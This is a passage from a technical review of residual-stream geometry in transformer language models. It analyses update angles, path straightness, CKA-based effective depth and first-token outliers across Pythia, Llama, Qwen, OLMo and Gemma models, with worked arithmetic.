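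Unequal steps can also produce right angles between updates. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the layers within one stage of an image network all estimate the same features, with the first layer making a rough estimate and later layers improving it. This account lies between refinement and averaging. In a 50-layer network, they found that the average estimation error was near zero in three of the four stages, and that the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

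Greff and colleagues also derive the best way to combine an old estimate with a new one. If all the new estimates are independent and equally accurate, their formula gives the one at layer k a weight of 1/k, which makes the stream a running average. From the second layer onwards, the updates in a running average are exactly perpendicular to one another, because each consists of what the new estimate adds to the average so far. Pure averaging can therefore give update angles of 90 degrees. But its steps shrink quickly, and the 24th is about one seventeenth as long as the second. Liu and colleagues found fairly even state angles through the middle of the stack, which fits equal steps better than shrinking ones.

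Cosines between the updates of distant layers help distinguish a correction shared by all the layers from a smooth, curving path. A shared correction gives the same cosine at every distance, while on a curving path the cosine is near 1 for neighbouring layers and falls with distance as the path turns.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a mixed arrangement, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the name of the building, and restored one internal state at a time to see which ones recovered the answer, Seattle. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that appeared to retrieve facts about the building and a later one that appeared to extract the city. In such a model, updates would be correlated within a group but not between groups. Averaging would also be weaker than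 if it ran across all the layers. With c = 0.05 and two groups of 12 layers, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.6 in each group, compared with 1.3 for all 24 layers together.

### Step length and alignment constrain each other

How far a vector moves in total depends on both the length of the steps and how well they line up. Suppose that each of L steps has length a/L, with a the same at every depth, and that the cosine averaged over all pairs of updates is c. The squared distance from start to finish is the sum of L squared lengths and L(L − 1) dot products:

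D² = a² [1/L + (1 − 1/L)c] ≈ a² (1/L + c)

| Layers | Distance if c = 0 | Distance if c = 0.05 | Distance if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.20a | 0.30a | 0.48a |
| 96 | 0.10a | 0.24a | 0.46a |
| 2,400 | 0.02a | 0.22a | 0.45a |

If the angle between successive states falls as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and the residual stream vectors stay about the same length, then unrelated updates would move those vectors only half as far in a model with four times as many layers. If the total movement instead stays about the same, the updates must share some direction on average, even if neighbouring ones look nearly perpendicular.

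The constraint depends on the step length. For L unrelated steps of length L^(−α), *MuCon* (2026) gives a summed variance of L^(1−2α), consistent with the earlier argument for 1/√L. If the steps have a positive average cosine c, this adds a term of about cL^(2−2α). At α = ½ the added term is cL, so the distance keeps growing with depth unless c falls as 1/L.

The cosine between updates falls in this way under Depth-μP, the 1/√L scheme in *Tensor Programs VI*. The learned parts of the updates are highly correlated across layers, but they are only of order 1/L. The random parts left over from initialization are of order 1/√L and make up most of each update's length, so the cosine between whole updates is only of order 1/L. In such a network, update angles near 90 degrees would be weak evidence about whether the layers had learned related corrections.

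With a multiplier of 1/L, the formula implies that the updates must share some direction for the total movement not to shrink with depth, provided the blocks' outputs before the multiplier stay the same size. *Don't be lazy* reports training transformers of 2 to 128 layers with this multiplier, and their loss kept improving with depth without retuning the learning rate. Training could also make the outputs larger, however, so the multiplier alone doesn't show that the updates in those models share a direction.

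Ordinary language models also don't take equal steps or keep the stream at a constant length. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows rapidly with depth, which by itself reduces the state angle, and that updates become much smaller relative to the stream around the middle layers. Unequal steps make averaging less effective. If half the layers in a 24-layer stack took steps one fifth as long as the rest, with the same cosine between every pair, the stack would average out noise only as well as about 17 layers with equal steps.

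### Correlated updates and correlated errors

Averaging layers' updates helps less when their errors are correlated, because an ensemble gains little from members that all make the same mistakes. Correlated updates don't necessarily mean correlated errors, since layers can also agree because they are all right.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, show the difference in small attention-only networks. The networks have to find the two examples in a prompt that best match a query and average their labels. Each layer makes its own prediction, and the output is the average of all L. Let A be the mean squared error of a single layer, and C the mean product of the errors of two different layers. Then

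loss = C + (A − C)/L

C measures the error that the layers share, which averaging cannot reduce. A − C is half the mean squared difference between two layers' errors, and averaging divides it by L. In these networks the shared error comes from attention. The right answer puts exactly half the weight on each of two examples and none on the others, but attention spreads its weights more smoothly, so the layers all tend to make similar errors.

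In an ordinary residual network, each layer's input depends on the earlier layers' outputs, so the layers do not make separate predictions. Peng and colleagues extend the formula to this case by multiplying each layer's change to the output by L and adding it to the starting prediction. This gives the prediction the network would make if every layer made the same change as that one.

The same scaling shows how updates can be correlated when errors are not. Suppose the vector needs to move by a distance of 1, and each update multiplied by L is a shared vector of length 1 plus independent noise of squared length 4. The cosine between updates is then 0.2, so the angle between them is 78 degrees. If the shared vector is exactly the movement required, the errors are just the independent noise, and the total squared error is 4/L, or 0.17 with 24 layers and 0.04 with 96. If the shared vector points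 30 degrees away from the right direction, the angle between updates is still 78 degrees, but the layers also share an error of squared length 0.27. The total squared error is then 0.43 with 24 layers and 0.31 with 96, and adding layers cannot bring it below 0.27.

One can also express this as a number of independent layers. Gahtan and colleagues base their measure of effective depth on a standard formula for how many independent samples a correlated series is worth. If every pair of layers has an error correlation of ρ, meaning C/A, the formula becomes

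L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, 24 layers are equivalent to 4.3 independent ones and 96 layers to 4.8, and adding more layers can never raise the number above 5. A cosine of 0.2 between updates does not imply such a limit.

Update cosines require only the model's internal vectors, while error correlations also require a correct answer and a way to read a prediction from each layer. The two measures can also give different results because some of the noise may lie in directions that hardly affect the prediction. Peng and colleagues' formula is exact for squared error, but language models train on a different loss, and their layers interact in more complicated ways. Peng and colleagues leave a rigorous version for such models to future work.

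## Angles and straightness of token paths in trained language models

In trained language models, the updates of neighbouring layers look almost unrelated in direction, but a token's whole path is straighter than it would be if the updates were unrelated. This can happen because a slight alignment between updates, too weak to notice in a single pair, adds up over forty layers.

### Angles in Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and OPT

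Liu and colleagues ran 4,800 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, through open models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and OPT families. At each of about 2 million token positions, they recorded the state angle for every layer and the update angle for every pair of neighbouring layers.

They describe Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, in most detail. Its first and last layers turn the stream by close to 90 degrees, and each layer in between turns it by a nearly constant 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. To see how many tokens fit this pattern, they treated each token's 24 state angles as one vector and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The tokens fell into two clusters. One contained 99.6% of the tokens and lay near an idealised token that turns by 0.45 radians in every middle layer. Under composition, easy inputs should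 finish early, but hardly any tokens did.

Across the Pythia models, the mean state angle in the middle layers falls roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. This is faster than it would fall with the orthogonal, equal-length updates from the start of this report. Those updates give a state angle of about 1/√l radians at layer l, which averages about 2/√L over the stack, so four times as many layers would halve the angle instead of quartering it. But the Pythia models also differ in width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

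Liu and colleagues describe the update angles only as "typically large", which they consider inconsistent with smooth dynamics. They plot the angles but give no average for each model size and fit no trend against depth. That trend would have helped separate smooth refinement from averaging. They also considered the angles inconclusive without a calibrated reference, and even their small networks trained on smooth targets ended up with update angles far from zero.

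Part of such a reference can be calculated. Suppose the stream keeps its length through the middle layers, which Liu and colleagues found to be roughly true, and every layer turns it by the same angle θ. The smoothest such path turns steadily in one plane. Each update is then the previous one rotated by θ, so the update angle is also θ. If every layer instead turns the stream in a new, unrelated direction, the cosine between neighbouring updates is

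−(1 − cos θ) / 2

This is slightly negative because an update has to point partly against the stream to keep its length constant, and the stream includes the previous update. The table takes the 26 degrees of Pythia-410M and applies the 1/L rule to other depths:

| Layers | State angle | Update angle if the stream turns steadily in one plane | Update angle if each turn is unrelated to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
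| 12 | 52° | 52° | 101° |
| 24 | 26° | 26° | 93° |
| 36 | 17° | 17° | 91° |
| 96 | 6° | 6° | 90° |

A 12-layer model could therefore have update angles of 52 degrees and still be as smooth as its state angles allow. In models with 24 or more layers, the two cases are far enough apart that even a rough average would distinguish them.

The state angles already rule out a nearly straight path. Over the 22 middle layers of Pythia-410M, turns of about 26 degrees add up to 567 degrees, whereas a vector whose tip moves along a straight line turns by at most 180 degrees in total. The updates themselves must therefore turn through at least the other 387 degrees, an average of at least 18 degrees per pair of neighbouring layers. Changes in length could make the update angles smaller, but not below this average. If all the turns were in a single plane, the vector would go round more than one and a half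 times. The stream more likely keeps turning into new planes, which makes the update angles larger.

### How straight the whole path is

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, measured the path as a whole, using the line-shape score that Gai and Zhang introduced in 2021. The score scales every update to length one, adds up the scaled updates, and divides the number of layers by the length of the sum:

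score = L / |u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L|, where u_l = Δh_l / |Δh_l|

If all the updates point the same way, the sum has length L and the score is 1. In general, if the average cosine between different updates is c, the earlier formula for the distance moved, applied to steps of length one, gives

score = L / √(L + L(L − 1)c) = √(L / (1 + (L − 1)c))

For mutually orthogonal updates c is zero, and the score is √L.

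Aubry and colleagues computed the score on 1,200 prompts from six standard benchmarks. It averaged 6.54 in models with random initial weights and 4.25 in trained ones. The scaled steps of an untrained model therefore carry the vector 15% as far as they would in a straight line, and training raises this to 24%. In Pythia-12B, they also measured the score over windows of 11 layers centred on layers 5, 15 and 30, and found that the path straightened during training, so the change is not confined to one end of the stack.

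Turning these averages into cosines requires some illustrative arithmetic. If the updates of an untrained model are orthogonal, a score of 6.54 corresponds to about 43 layers. One stack of 43 layers can then stand in for all the models, although the real ones have between 12 and 80. Several quite different arrangements of its updates give about the trained score:

| Arrangement of 43 updates | Angle between neighbouring updates | Cosine ten layers apart | Score |
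|---|---|---|---|
| All orthogonal | 90° | 0 | 6.6 |
| Every pair has a cosine of 0.033 | 88° | 0.033 | 4.2 |
| Neighbours have a cosine of 0.41, which falls geometrically with distance | 66° | 0.0001 | 4.3 |
| Eight neighbouring layers point the same way and the rest are orthogonal | 0° within the group, 90° elsewhere | 0 | 4.3 |

In the row with a geometric fall, updates k layers apart have a cosine of 0.41ᵏ. For a long stack, the squared length of the sum is then about L(1 + 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or 2.4 times its value for orthogonal updates.

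These rows would support different accounts of how the layers divide the work. A cosine of 0.033 between every pair of updates would be consistent with averaging around a shared correction, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5 for the whole stack. In the geometric fall, the path holds its direction for two or three layers and then loses it. The group of eight could be layers that share one job. Liu and colleagues describe the correlation between neighbouring updates as generally weak, which would be hard to say of a cosine of 0.41. Their result favours a faint alignment spread over many layers, although the two studies used different texts and mostly different models.

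The figure of 43 layers is uncertain. The square roots of the depths of the models that Aubry and colleagues list average about 5.8, less than the untrained score of 6.54. The models they scored may have been deeper on average than the full list, or untrained updates may point slightly against one another. If orthogonal updates would score 5.8, the average cosine in trained models is 0.026 instead of 0.033, so the alignment is small in either case.

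A small average cosine could also come from a direction shared by all tokens and texts, rather than from layers making similar changes specific to each token. If every update had a cosine of 0.18 with one such direction and the updates were otherwise unrelated, each pair would have a cosine of 0.18², or about 0.033, which is enough to explain the whole difference. A layer that adds the same vector to every token would contribute to this direction. Subtracting each layer's average update over many tokens and recomputing the score would test this explanation.

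*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) reports that updates concentrate in a low-dimensional subspace. If they effectively occupied 50 dimensions, the cosine between two updates would typically be about 0.14 in magnitude by chance, compared with 0.03 for random directions in the full width of Pythia-410M. A cosine of 0.1 for a single pair could then easily arise by chance. But chance cosines are as often negative as positive, so a positive average over hundreds of pairs would also require the updates to tend to point in a common direction.

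### Correlated units and curved paths in Llama 3.1

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) applied neuroscientists' methods for studying populations of neurons to Llama 3.1 8B. Fernando and Guitchounts took 1,000 short passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the last token's stream before every attention and MLP sublayer, which gave 64 points along a 32-layer path. They call each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates a unit.

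Across passages, the value of a typical unit at one point correlated with its value at the next. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth, as did the cosines between successive states. A residual connection copies every coordinate forward, whichever axes one chooses, so this continuity is to be expected, though Fernando and Guitchounts found it surprising because nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates. If each sublayer adds an independent amount of equal variance, the correlation between successive points after l steps is √(l/(l + 1)), as is the cosine between states. This is above 0.8 after two steps, above 0.9 after five and 0.99 after fifty. Accumulation alone therefore accounts for both the strong correlations and their rise, as Gahtan and colleagues showed for CKA.

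They also plotted each unit's value against its gradient, or how fast the value changed from one sublayer to the next. The units appeared to circle, averaging 10.74 rotations over the stack, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled. They compare this to unstable periodic orbits, a kind of motion found in dynamical systems. However, any value that fluctuates will circle clockwise on these axes, because a unit with a positive gradient tends to move right and one with a negative gradient tends to move left.

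A random walk would produce almost exactly the measured amount of rotation. If the steps are independent and normally distributed, and the gradient at each point is calculated from the points on either side, as is usual, the direction of travel on the plot turns by an average of 64 degrees at each point. A path of 64 points has 62 such turns, which add up to about 11 rotations. Shuffling the points removes the rotations because it breaks the link between a unit's value and its gradient, so the shuffled control doesn't distinguish organised dynamics from a random walk.

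The curved paths are similarly ambiguous, because a path can look smooth in two dimensions without taking smooth steps in the full space. Fernando and Guitchounts compressed the stream's 4,096 coordinates to two, once with PCA and once with a neural network trained to reconstruct the stream from two numbers. In the neural network's version, the average path curved through the early layers, then straightened, with larger gaps between points. But a random walk in very many dimensions also traces a smooth curve, a parabola, when projected onto its own first two principal components, which capture about 76% of its variance. Fernando and Guitchounts pooled a thousand passages, which complicates the comparison.

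Accumulation of equal steps doesn't explain everything Fernando and Guitchounts found. The steps grew longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. They call this acceleration, but longer steps need not point in the same direction. They also estimated that the mutual information between successive values of a unit fell sharply in the early layers, even as the correlations rose. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, linear or not, and for normally distributed values it rises with correlation. They suggest that the model spreads information across more dimensions. The formula in their paper might also be responsible, since it adds up probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells. Densities fall as activations grow, so the estimate could fall too.

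The most direct evidence that the steps in a path are related comes from an experiment that displaced the residual stream. Using a single prompt, the experiment replaced the stream at a chosen layer with points from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then followed it for 12 sublayers. If updates didn't depend on the stream, a displaced vector would stay displaced by the same amount. In the full paper, the stream tended to return towards its original path after displacement at layers 7, 15 and 23, but took highly variable paths after displacement at layers 0 and 31.

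In a later, shorter version for a neuroscience conference, Fernando and Guitchounts report a preliminary finding that the stream is pulled back after displacement at layers 0 and 7 but moves elsewhere at later layers. This differs from the full paper's results for the first layer and much of the middle of the network. The replacement was also drastic, because it set every direction outside the plane to its average value, which produced a vector unlike any real token's. The full paper acknowledges that the method may not capture how a model responds to subtler changes.

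If some layers push the stream back towards a path, their updates will partly cancel earlier ones. That would make update angles larger, as in the earlier example of layers that undo each other's noise, so self-correction could make a path look less smooth.

### Updates that lengthen the stream

Two updates that both point partly along the stream share a direction for that reason, even if they turn the stream in unrelated ways.

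Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's update and the incoming stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and then mostly negative until around the middle of the stack, where it switched sharply to positive. They interpret negative values as erasing features, positive values as strengthening existing ones, and values near zero as writing new ones. They note that this interpretation is weakened because models probably store many features in overlapping directions, and because an update that erases one feature while writing another would hide the new one. They also analysed Qwen 3 models, and in the published version they add the OLMo 2 family and still describe a clear transition between the two halves.

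Some of the negative cosines may only reflect limits on the stream's growth, which would be a simpler explanation than layers erasing particular features. If the stream turns by 26 degrees without growing, the update must have a cosine of −0.22 with it, even if every layer turns it in an unrelated direction. Every step of a random walk over the surface of a sphere has a negative cosine for the same reason.

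*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports the late shift towards the stream's direction in most of its models, which come from five families and have up to 14 billion parameters, but Phi-1 shows the opposite trend. The pretrained models showed no consistent difference between easy and hard puzzles about family relationships. After training on these puzzles, nearly all the models had lower cosines on the harder ones, which the study interprets as more novel computation.

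Updates that lengthen the stream can align with each other without turning it in a common direction. Suppose each late update has a cosine of 0.3 with the stream, and the stream's direction barely changes over those layers. Any two of these updates then have a cosine of about 0.09, even if their other parts are unrelated. If this is true of the last 21 updates in the 43-layer stack and all the rest are orthogonal, the line-shape score falls from 6.6 to 4.8. In this example, lengthening alone produces about two-thirds of the alignment needed to reach the trained average.

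One way to check is to split each update into parallel and perpendicular parts, as He and colleagues do. If the perpendicular parts of late updates were also aligned, lengthening could not be the whole explanation. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Aubry and colleagues report this comparison.

The influence can also run the other way. Suppose all updates have equal length and every pair has a cosine of c. The stream is the sum of the earlier updates, so after l layers the next one has a cosine with it of

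c√l / √(1 + (l − 1)c)

With c = 0.033, this is 0.07 after 5 layers, 0.12 after 20 and 0.14 after 40. A weak alignment that is the same at every layer can therefore produce a gradual rise with depth. The sharp change of sign in Llama 3.1 70B, however, requires late layers to behave differently from early ones.

Growth in the residual stream's length can also be misleading, because a straight path and one that turns sharply at every layer can produce the same growth. Aubry and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in most trained models, while untrained models take steps of about equal length. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. Updates parallel to the stream and 4.5% as long would produce this growth along a straight line. Perpendicular updates 30% as long as the stream would produce it too, but they would turn the stream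 by 17 degrees at every layer and could be unrelated to one another.

Exponential growth can therefore accompany either a straight path or a random walk. Aubry and colleagues show that exponential growth and a straight path would both occur if the layers' Jacobians (which describe how small changes in a layer's input affect its output) were perfectly coupled and the starting vector lay along one of their shared directions. They do not generally expect the starting vector of a real path to lie exactly along such a direction.

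When steps grow with depth, the last few dominate any picture of the path. For 43 orthogonal updates, each 11% longer than the one before, the total path length is 4.3 times the distance from start to finish. With equal steps, it is 6.6 times that distance. Growth alone would therefore make unrelated updates look about as straight as a trained model's path. The line-shape score avoids this by rescaling every step to the same length, so its fall during training is better evidence of straightness than the two-dimensional plots in which tokens appear to shoot outwards.

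### Jumps at the ends of the stack and at outlier tokens

The first and last layers of the Pythia models turn the residual stream by large angles, and these angles are about as large in deep models as in shallow ones. A smooth curve could therefore describe at most the part of the path between these two layers.

The first layer probably turns the stream so far because the embedding is short. An update perpendicular to the embedding has to be 5.7 times as long as the embedding to turn the stream by 80 degrees. After such an update, the embedding makes up only a small part of the stream, and the path effectively starts from the first layer's update. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* omits the first quarter of the layers and the final layer from its plots of updates because the first few layers and the last contribute much more than the rest.

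The jump at the last layer may partly come from how researchers record that layer's output. A transformer normalises the stream once more before predicting the next token, and this step usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can change the vector's direction. Aubry and colleagues include this normalisation in their definition of the last layer and note that an abrupt change may occur there. Liu and colleagues took their states from the Hugging Face library, which normally returns the final state of these models after normalisation. They also found that the stream's length changes sharply at the last layer, as it would under normalisation.

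But normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' outputs grow again relative to the stream in the last few layers. In the OPT models, by contrast, the last layer doesn't turn the stream by a large angle on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last several layers of the OPT models together perform a fixed operation.

In Pythia-410M, the 0.4% of tokens outside the main cluster follow a different path from the rest. Liu and colleagues matched them to an idealised token that turns in the first seven layers, stays still for 16, and turns again at the end. The ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. But 0.4% of 2 million tokens is about 8,000, and there were only 4,800 documents, so the cluster must contain other tokens. In OPT-13B, the corresponding cluster held 1.3% of tokens and was harder to separate from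 the main one.

These tokens may only seem to stop. In GPT-2 XL, the first token's stream grows much faster in the early layers than other tokens' streams do. If a stream is 100 times as long as the update it receives, that update can turn it by at most 0.6 degrees. A state angle near zero can therefore mean either that the layers add very little or that the stream has become very long. Comparing the lengths of the updates would show which applies.

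## Similarity of layers measured across many inputs

Angles compare vectors one token at a time. Researchers can also run thousands of inputs through a model and check whether inputs that are similar at one layer are also similar at another. Gahtan and colleagues compared the updates that layers of Llama 3.1 8B make across passages, and found that neighbouring layers' updates have an average similarity of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model's updates token by token and reports an average cosine of about −0.2, so neighbouring updates point slightly against each other on average. Both results can be correct, because neighbouring layers can respond to the same differences between inputs but write their responses in different directions.

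### Centered kernel alignment and effective depth

To compare two layers with CKA, put the vectors from each layer in a table, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Then subtract each column's mean, so that only differences between inputs remain. If the two tables are H and H′,

CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent definition is easier to picture. For each layer, list the dot products between all pairs of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two lists. It equals 1 when both layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, whatever the pattern's overall size and whichever way it faces in the stream.

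Gahtan and colleagues combine these scores into one effective depth per model. With L layers, and ρ(k) for the average CKA of layers k apart, it is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where the sum runs over k from 1 to L − 1. This simplifies to 1 divided by the average CKA over all L² pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. D is 1 if every layer arranges the inputs identically, and L if no two layers have anything in common.

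A model whose updates are unrelated still has a very low effective depth. Suppose the stream starts at zero, every layer's updates have the same covariance matrix Σ across inputs, and updates from different layers have no covariance. The stream after layer i then has covariance iΣ. A later layer j has covariance jΣ, and the two share only the first i updates, so the covariance between them is iΣ. This gives the ratio quoted earlier:

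CKA(h_i, h_j) = i²‖Σ‖² / (i‖Σ‖ · j‖Σ‖) = i/j

For a fixed j, adding up i/j over all earlier layers gives (j − 1)/2, and adding that up over all j gives L(L − 1)/4. Each pair counts twice, and the L layers paired with themselves add L, so the total is L(L + 1)/2. Dividing L² by this total gives the reference value:

D = 2L / (L + 1)

If each layer's update were unrelated to the others, the effective depth would be below 2 no matter how many layers the model had. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it would be 64/33, or 1.94. The measured value is 1.47, which is 24% lower. The average CKA over all pairs of layers is 0.68, compared with 0.52 for unrelated updates. An effective depth of 1.47 therefore doesn't mean that the model uses only one or two of its layers.

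### Sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models on 10,000 passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. They averaged each layer's vectors over all the tokens in a passage, up to 512, so each row of the table represents a passage. Fifteen models fell below the reference, and models from the same family had similar gaps: 32 to 44% for Qwen3.5, 40 to 41% for OLMo-2 and 23 to 28% for Pythia. Qwen3.5-4B's gap of 44% is close to the largest possible for a 32-layer model, which is 48% because effective depth can't be less than 1.

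The reference assumes that updates are equal in size and that the stream starts at zero, so Gahtan and colleagues also calculated references closer to each model. When they used the measured update sizes but still assumed no covariance between layers, all sixteen models fell below the reference, with or without the initial embedding. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reference is about 2.5. Adding the measured similarities between updates lowers it to about 1.06, which is below the real value. The reference also falls below the real value in the other fifteen models. The researchers conclude that correlated updates largely explain why the states are so alike.

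The last reference overshoots, though, perhaps partly because CKA is never negative. An update that cancels an earlier one counts as similar to it, so a calculation based on CKA treats the two as reinforcing each other.

### Very long first-token vectors

In many models, including GPT-2 XL, the first token's vector grows longer than the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is 310 times their length at layer 2. When vectors are averaged over a passage, a vector that long can outweigh hundreds of ordinary tokens. Llama's tokenizer starts every passage with the same marker, and the first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is the same in every passage. Subtracting the mean across passages would remove its contribution if all passages had the same number of tokens. But it makes up more of the average in shorter passages, so the similarity scores may partly reflect passage length.

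Gahtan and colleagues repeated the measurement in several ways. They used only the second token, rescaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, or removed the directions in which passages vary most. The table shows the gap below the reference for six of the models:

| Model | Effective depth | Original gap | Second token only | Tokens rescaled | Top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
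| Pythia-1.4B | 1.42 | 26% | 14% | 42% | 37% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.15 | 41% | 35% | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.09 | 44% | 27% | 45% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.47 | 24% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.54 | 21% | 33% | 42% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.30 | −18% | 42% | 34% | 31% |

Gemma-3-12B is the only one of the sixteen models above the reference in the original measurement, and it falls below in every control. All sixteen models are below the reference when the tokens are rescaled or the top direction is removed. In the second-token test, all but the six-layer Pythia-70M are below it. The controls also remove much of the difference between model families. With tokens rescaled, Llama and Mistral give results much like OLMo-2's.

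The length of the first vector alone doesn't explain the Gemma exception, because it peaks at 11 times the usual length in Gemma-3-12B, far less than in Llama. Gemma-3-27B is also above the reference, by 8%, and Gemma-3-4B is just below it. Gahtan and colleagues switched off some of the normalisation in these trained models. The anomaly grew in all three when they removed the normalisation of attention queries and keys, the vectors that attention uses to match tokens. When they removed the normalisation that follows each sublayer, the anomaly disappeared and the gap rose to almost its maximum. A randomly initialised Gemma-3-4B had no anomaly, and neither did small Gemma models after brief training. The architecture affects the anomaly's size, but producing the anomaly seems to require longer or larger-scale training.

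### Untrained models and training checkpoints

Untrained models also have the gap, which suggests that it doesn't come from layers learning to work together. Llama 3.1 8B with random weights has an effective depth of about 1.1, lower than the trained model's and 43% below the reference. Gahtan and colleagues tested seven models with five sets of random weights each, and the choice of random weights made almost no difference. Training shifted effective depth by a small but consistent amount, upward in Llama and the larger OLMo-2 models and downward in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-2-1B.

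Random layers add nearly perpendicular updates for any one token, but the states can still be similar across layers. A random layer usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it roughly preserves the arrangement of the inputs even though its update points in a new direction. The states would also stay similar if the initial embedding were much longer than the updates. Measuring the CKA of updates in untrained models would help tell these explanations apart, but Gahtan and colleagues report it only for trained models.

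Checkpoints saved during training also give little sign that the gap is learned. In OLMo-2-13B, the gap stays between 40 and 43% from initialisation to 5 trillion tokens. In OLMo-2-1B, it is about 40% at 21 billion tokens, the earliest trained checkpoint measured. In Pythia-1.4B, it shrinks from 44% at 2 billion tokens to 26% at 300 billion.

The Pythia result is surprising because Aubry and colleagues found that token paths in Pythia-12B straighten during training, which should make the states more alike, not less. The first token may explain much of the discrepancy, since rescaling the tokens raises the final gap in Pythia-1.4B from 26% to 42%. If the first token's vector lengthened during training, the gap could have shrunk even though ordinary tokens' states stayed about as similar as before.

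### How similar updates can be perpendicular

The apparent conflict is greatest for updates. Gahtan and colleagues found that the average CKA between neighbouring updates in six models ranged from 0.60 in Qwen3.5-27B to 0.85 in OLMo-2-1B. Updates from distant layers are similar too, and the average over all pairs in Llama 3.1 8B is about 0.7.

Patrawala and colleagues measured cosines between different layers' updates on about 100,000 tokens from WikiText. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, neighbouring updates typically had average cosines between −0.15 and −0.3, and the cosines were most negative in the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart mostly had cosines near zero or above. GPT-2 and Phi models didn't show this pattern. A cosine of −0.2 is an angle of 102 degrees, which is compatible with Liu and colleagues' description of update angles as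 large. The stream keeping a constant length isn't enough to explain a cosine this negative. The earlier formula for unrelated turns gives only about −0.03 when updates are 0.37 times as long as the stream, the average ratio that Gahtan and colleagues measured in Llama.

A small example shows how CKA can miss the angle completely. Layers A and B each process three inputs in a two-dimensional stream:

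| Input | Layer A's update | Layer B's update | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 90° |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 90° |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 90° |

Every column already has a mean of zero. HᵀH for layer A has a single nonzero entry, 2² + 1² + 1² = 6. Layer B's matrix and the matrix that combines the two also have a single nonzero entry of 6. CKA is therefore 6²/(6 × 6) = 1, although the updates are perpendicular for every input. Both layers separate input 1 from the other two in the same way, but along different coordinates. If layer B instead wrote the opposite of layer A's update, the angle would be 180 degrees and CKA would still be 1.

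In this example, the states are as similar as the updates. For input 1, the stream turns 45 degrees, from (2, 0) after layer A to (2, 2) after layer B, yet the CKA between the two states is 1. The reference for unrelated updates would be 1/2. In that reference, "orthogonal" means that updates have no covariance across inputs, which is stricter than being perpendicular for each token. A model can therefore fall well below the reference even if its updates are all perpendicular.

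CKA adds up the squares of all d² covariances between the coordinates of one update and those of the next. The average dot product, after centring, includes only the d covariances between matching coordinates, and positive and negative ones cancel. If a layer reversed the previous layer's update in 60% of coordinates and repeated it in the other 40%, with equal variance in every coordinate, the cosine would be −0.2 and CKA would be 1. Using the layers' Jacobians, Patrawala and colleagues report a milder mixture of this kind, in which a layer corrects its predecessor in one set of directions and reinforces it in a smaller set.

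Reversal alone doesn't explain the high CKA scores. If each update were −0.2 times the previous one plus an unrelated part, with the same covariance overall, CKA would be only 0.2², or 0.04. The rest of the 0.81 could come from rotation, as in the example, or from differences in how the two studies processed their data.

One difference is that Gahtan and colleagues averaged over tokens before comparing layers. Suppose each update has a part common to the whole passage, perhaps reflecting its topic, and a token-specific part with 25 times the squared length. If two layers have the same common part but unrelated token-specific parts, their token-level cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04. Averaging over 500 independent tokens shrinks the squared length of the token-specific part to 0.05 times that of the common part. This raises the cosine to 0.95 and CKA to about 0.91, without any rotation. Real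 tokens aren't independent, so the effect would be weaker, but averaging still gives more weight to what a passage's tokens have in common.

CKA also gives extra weight to the directions with the most variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that a principal component's influence on CKA depends on the square of its variance. Suppose two layers share one direction that holds 10% of the variance, and the other 90% is unrelated and spread evenly over 999 directions. CKA is then 0.93, while the average cosine is only about 0.1. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested this on BERT, an older language model, by deleting components of the last layer's representation, starting with the smallest. CKA didn't show a detectable difference until 97% of them were gone. By then, the accuracy of a classifier using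 the representation had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

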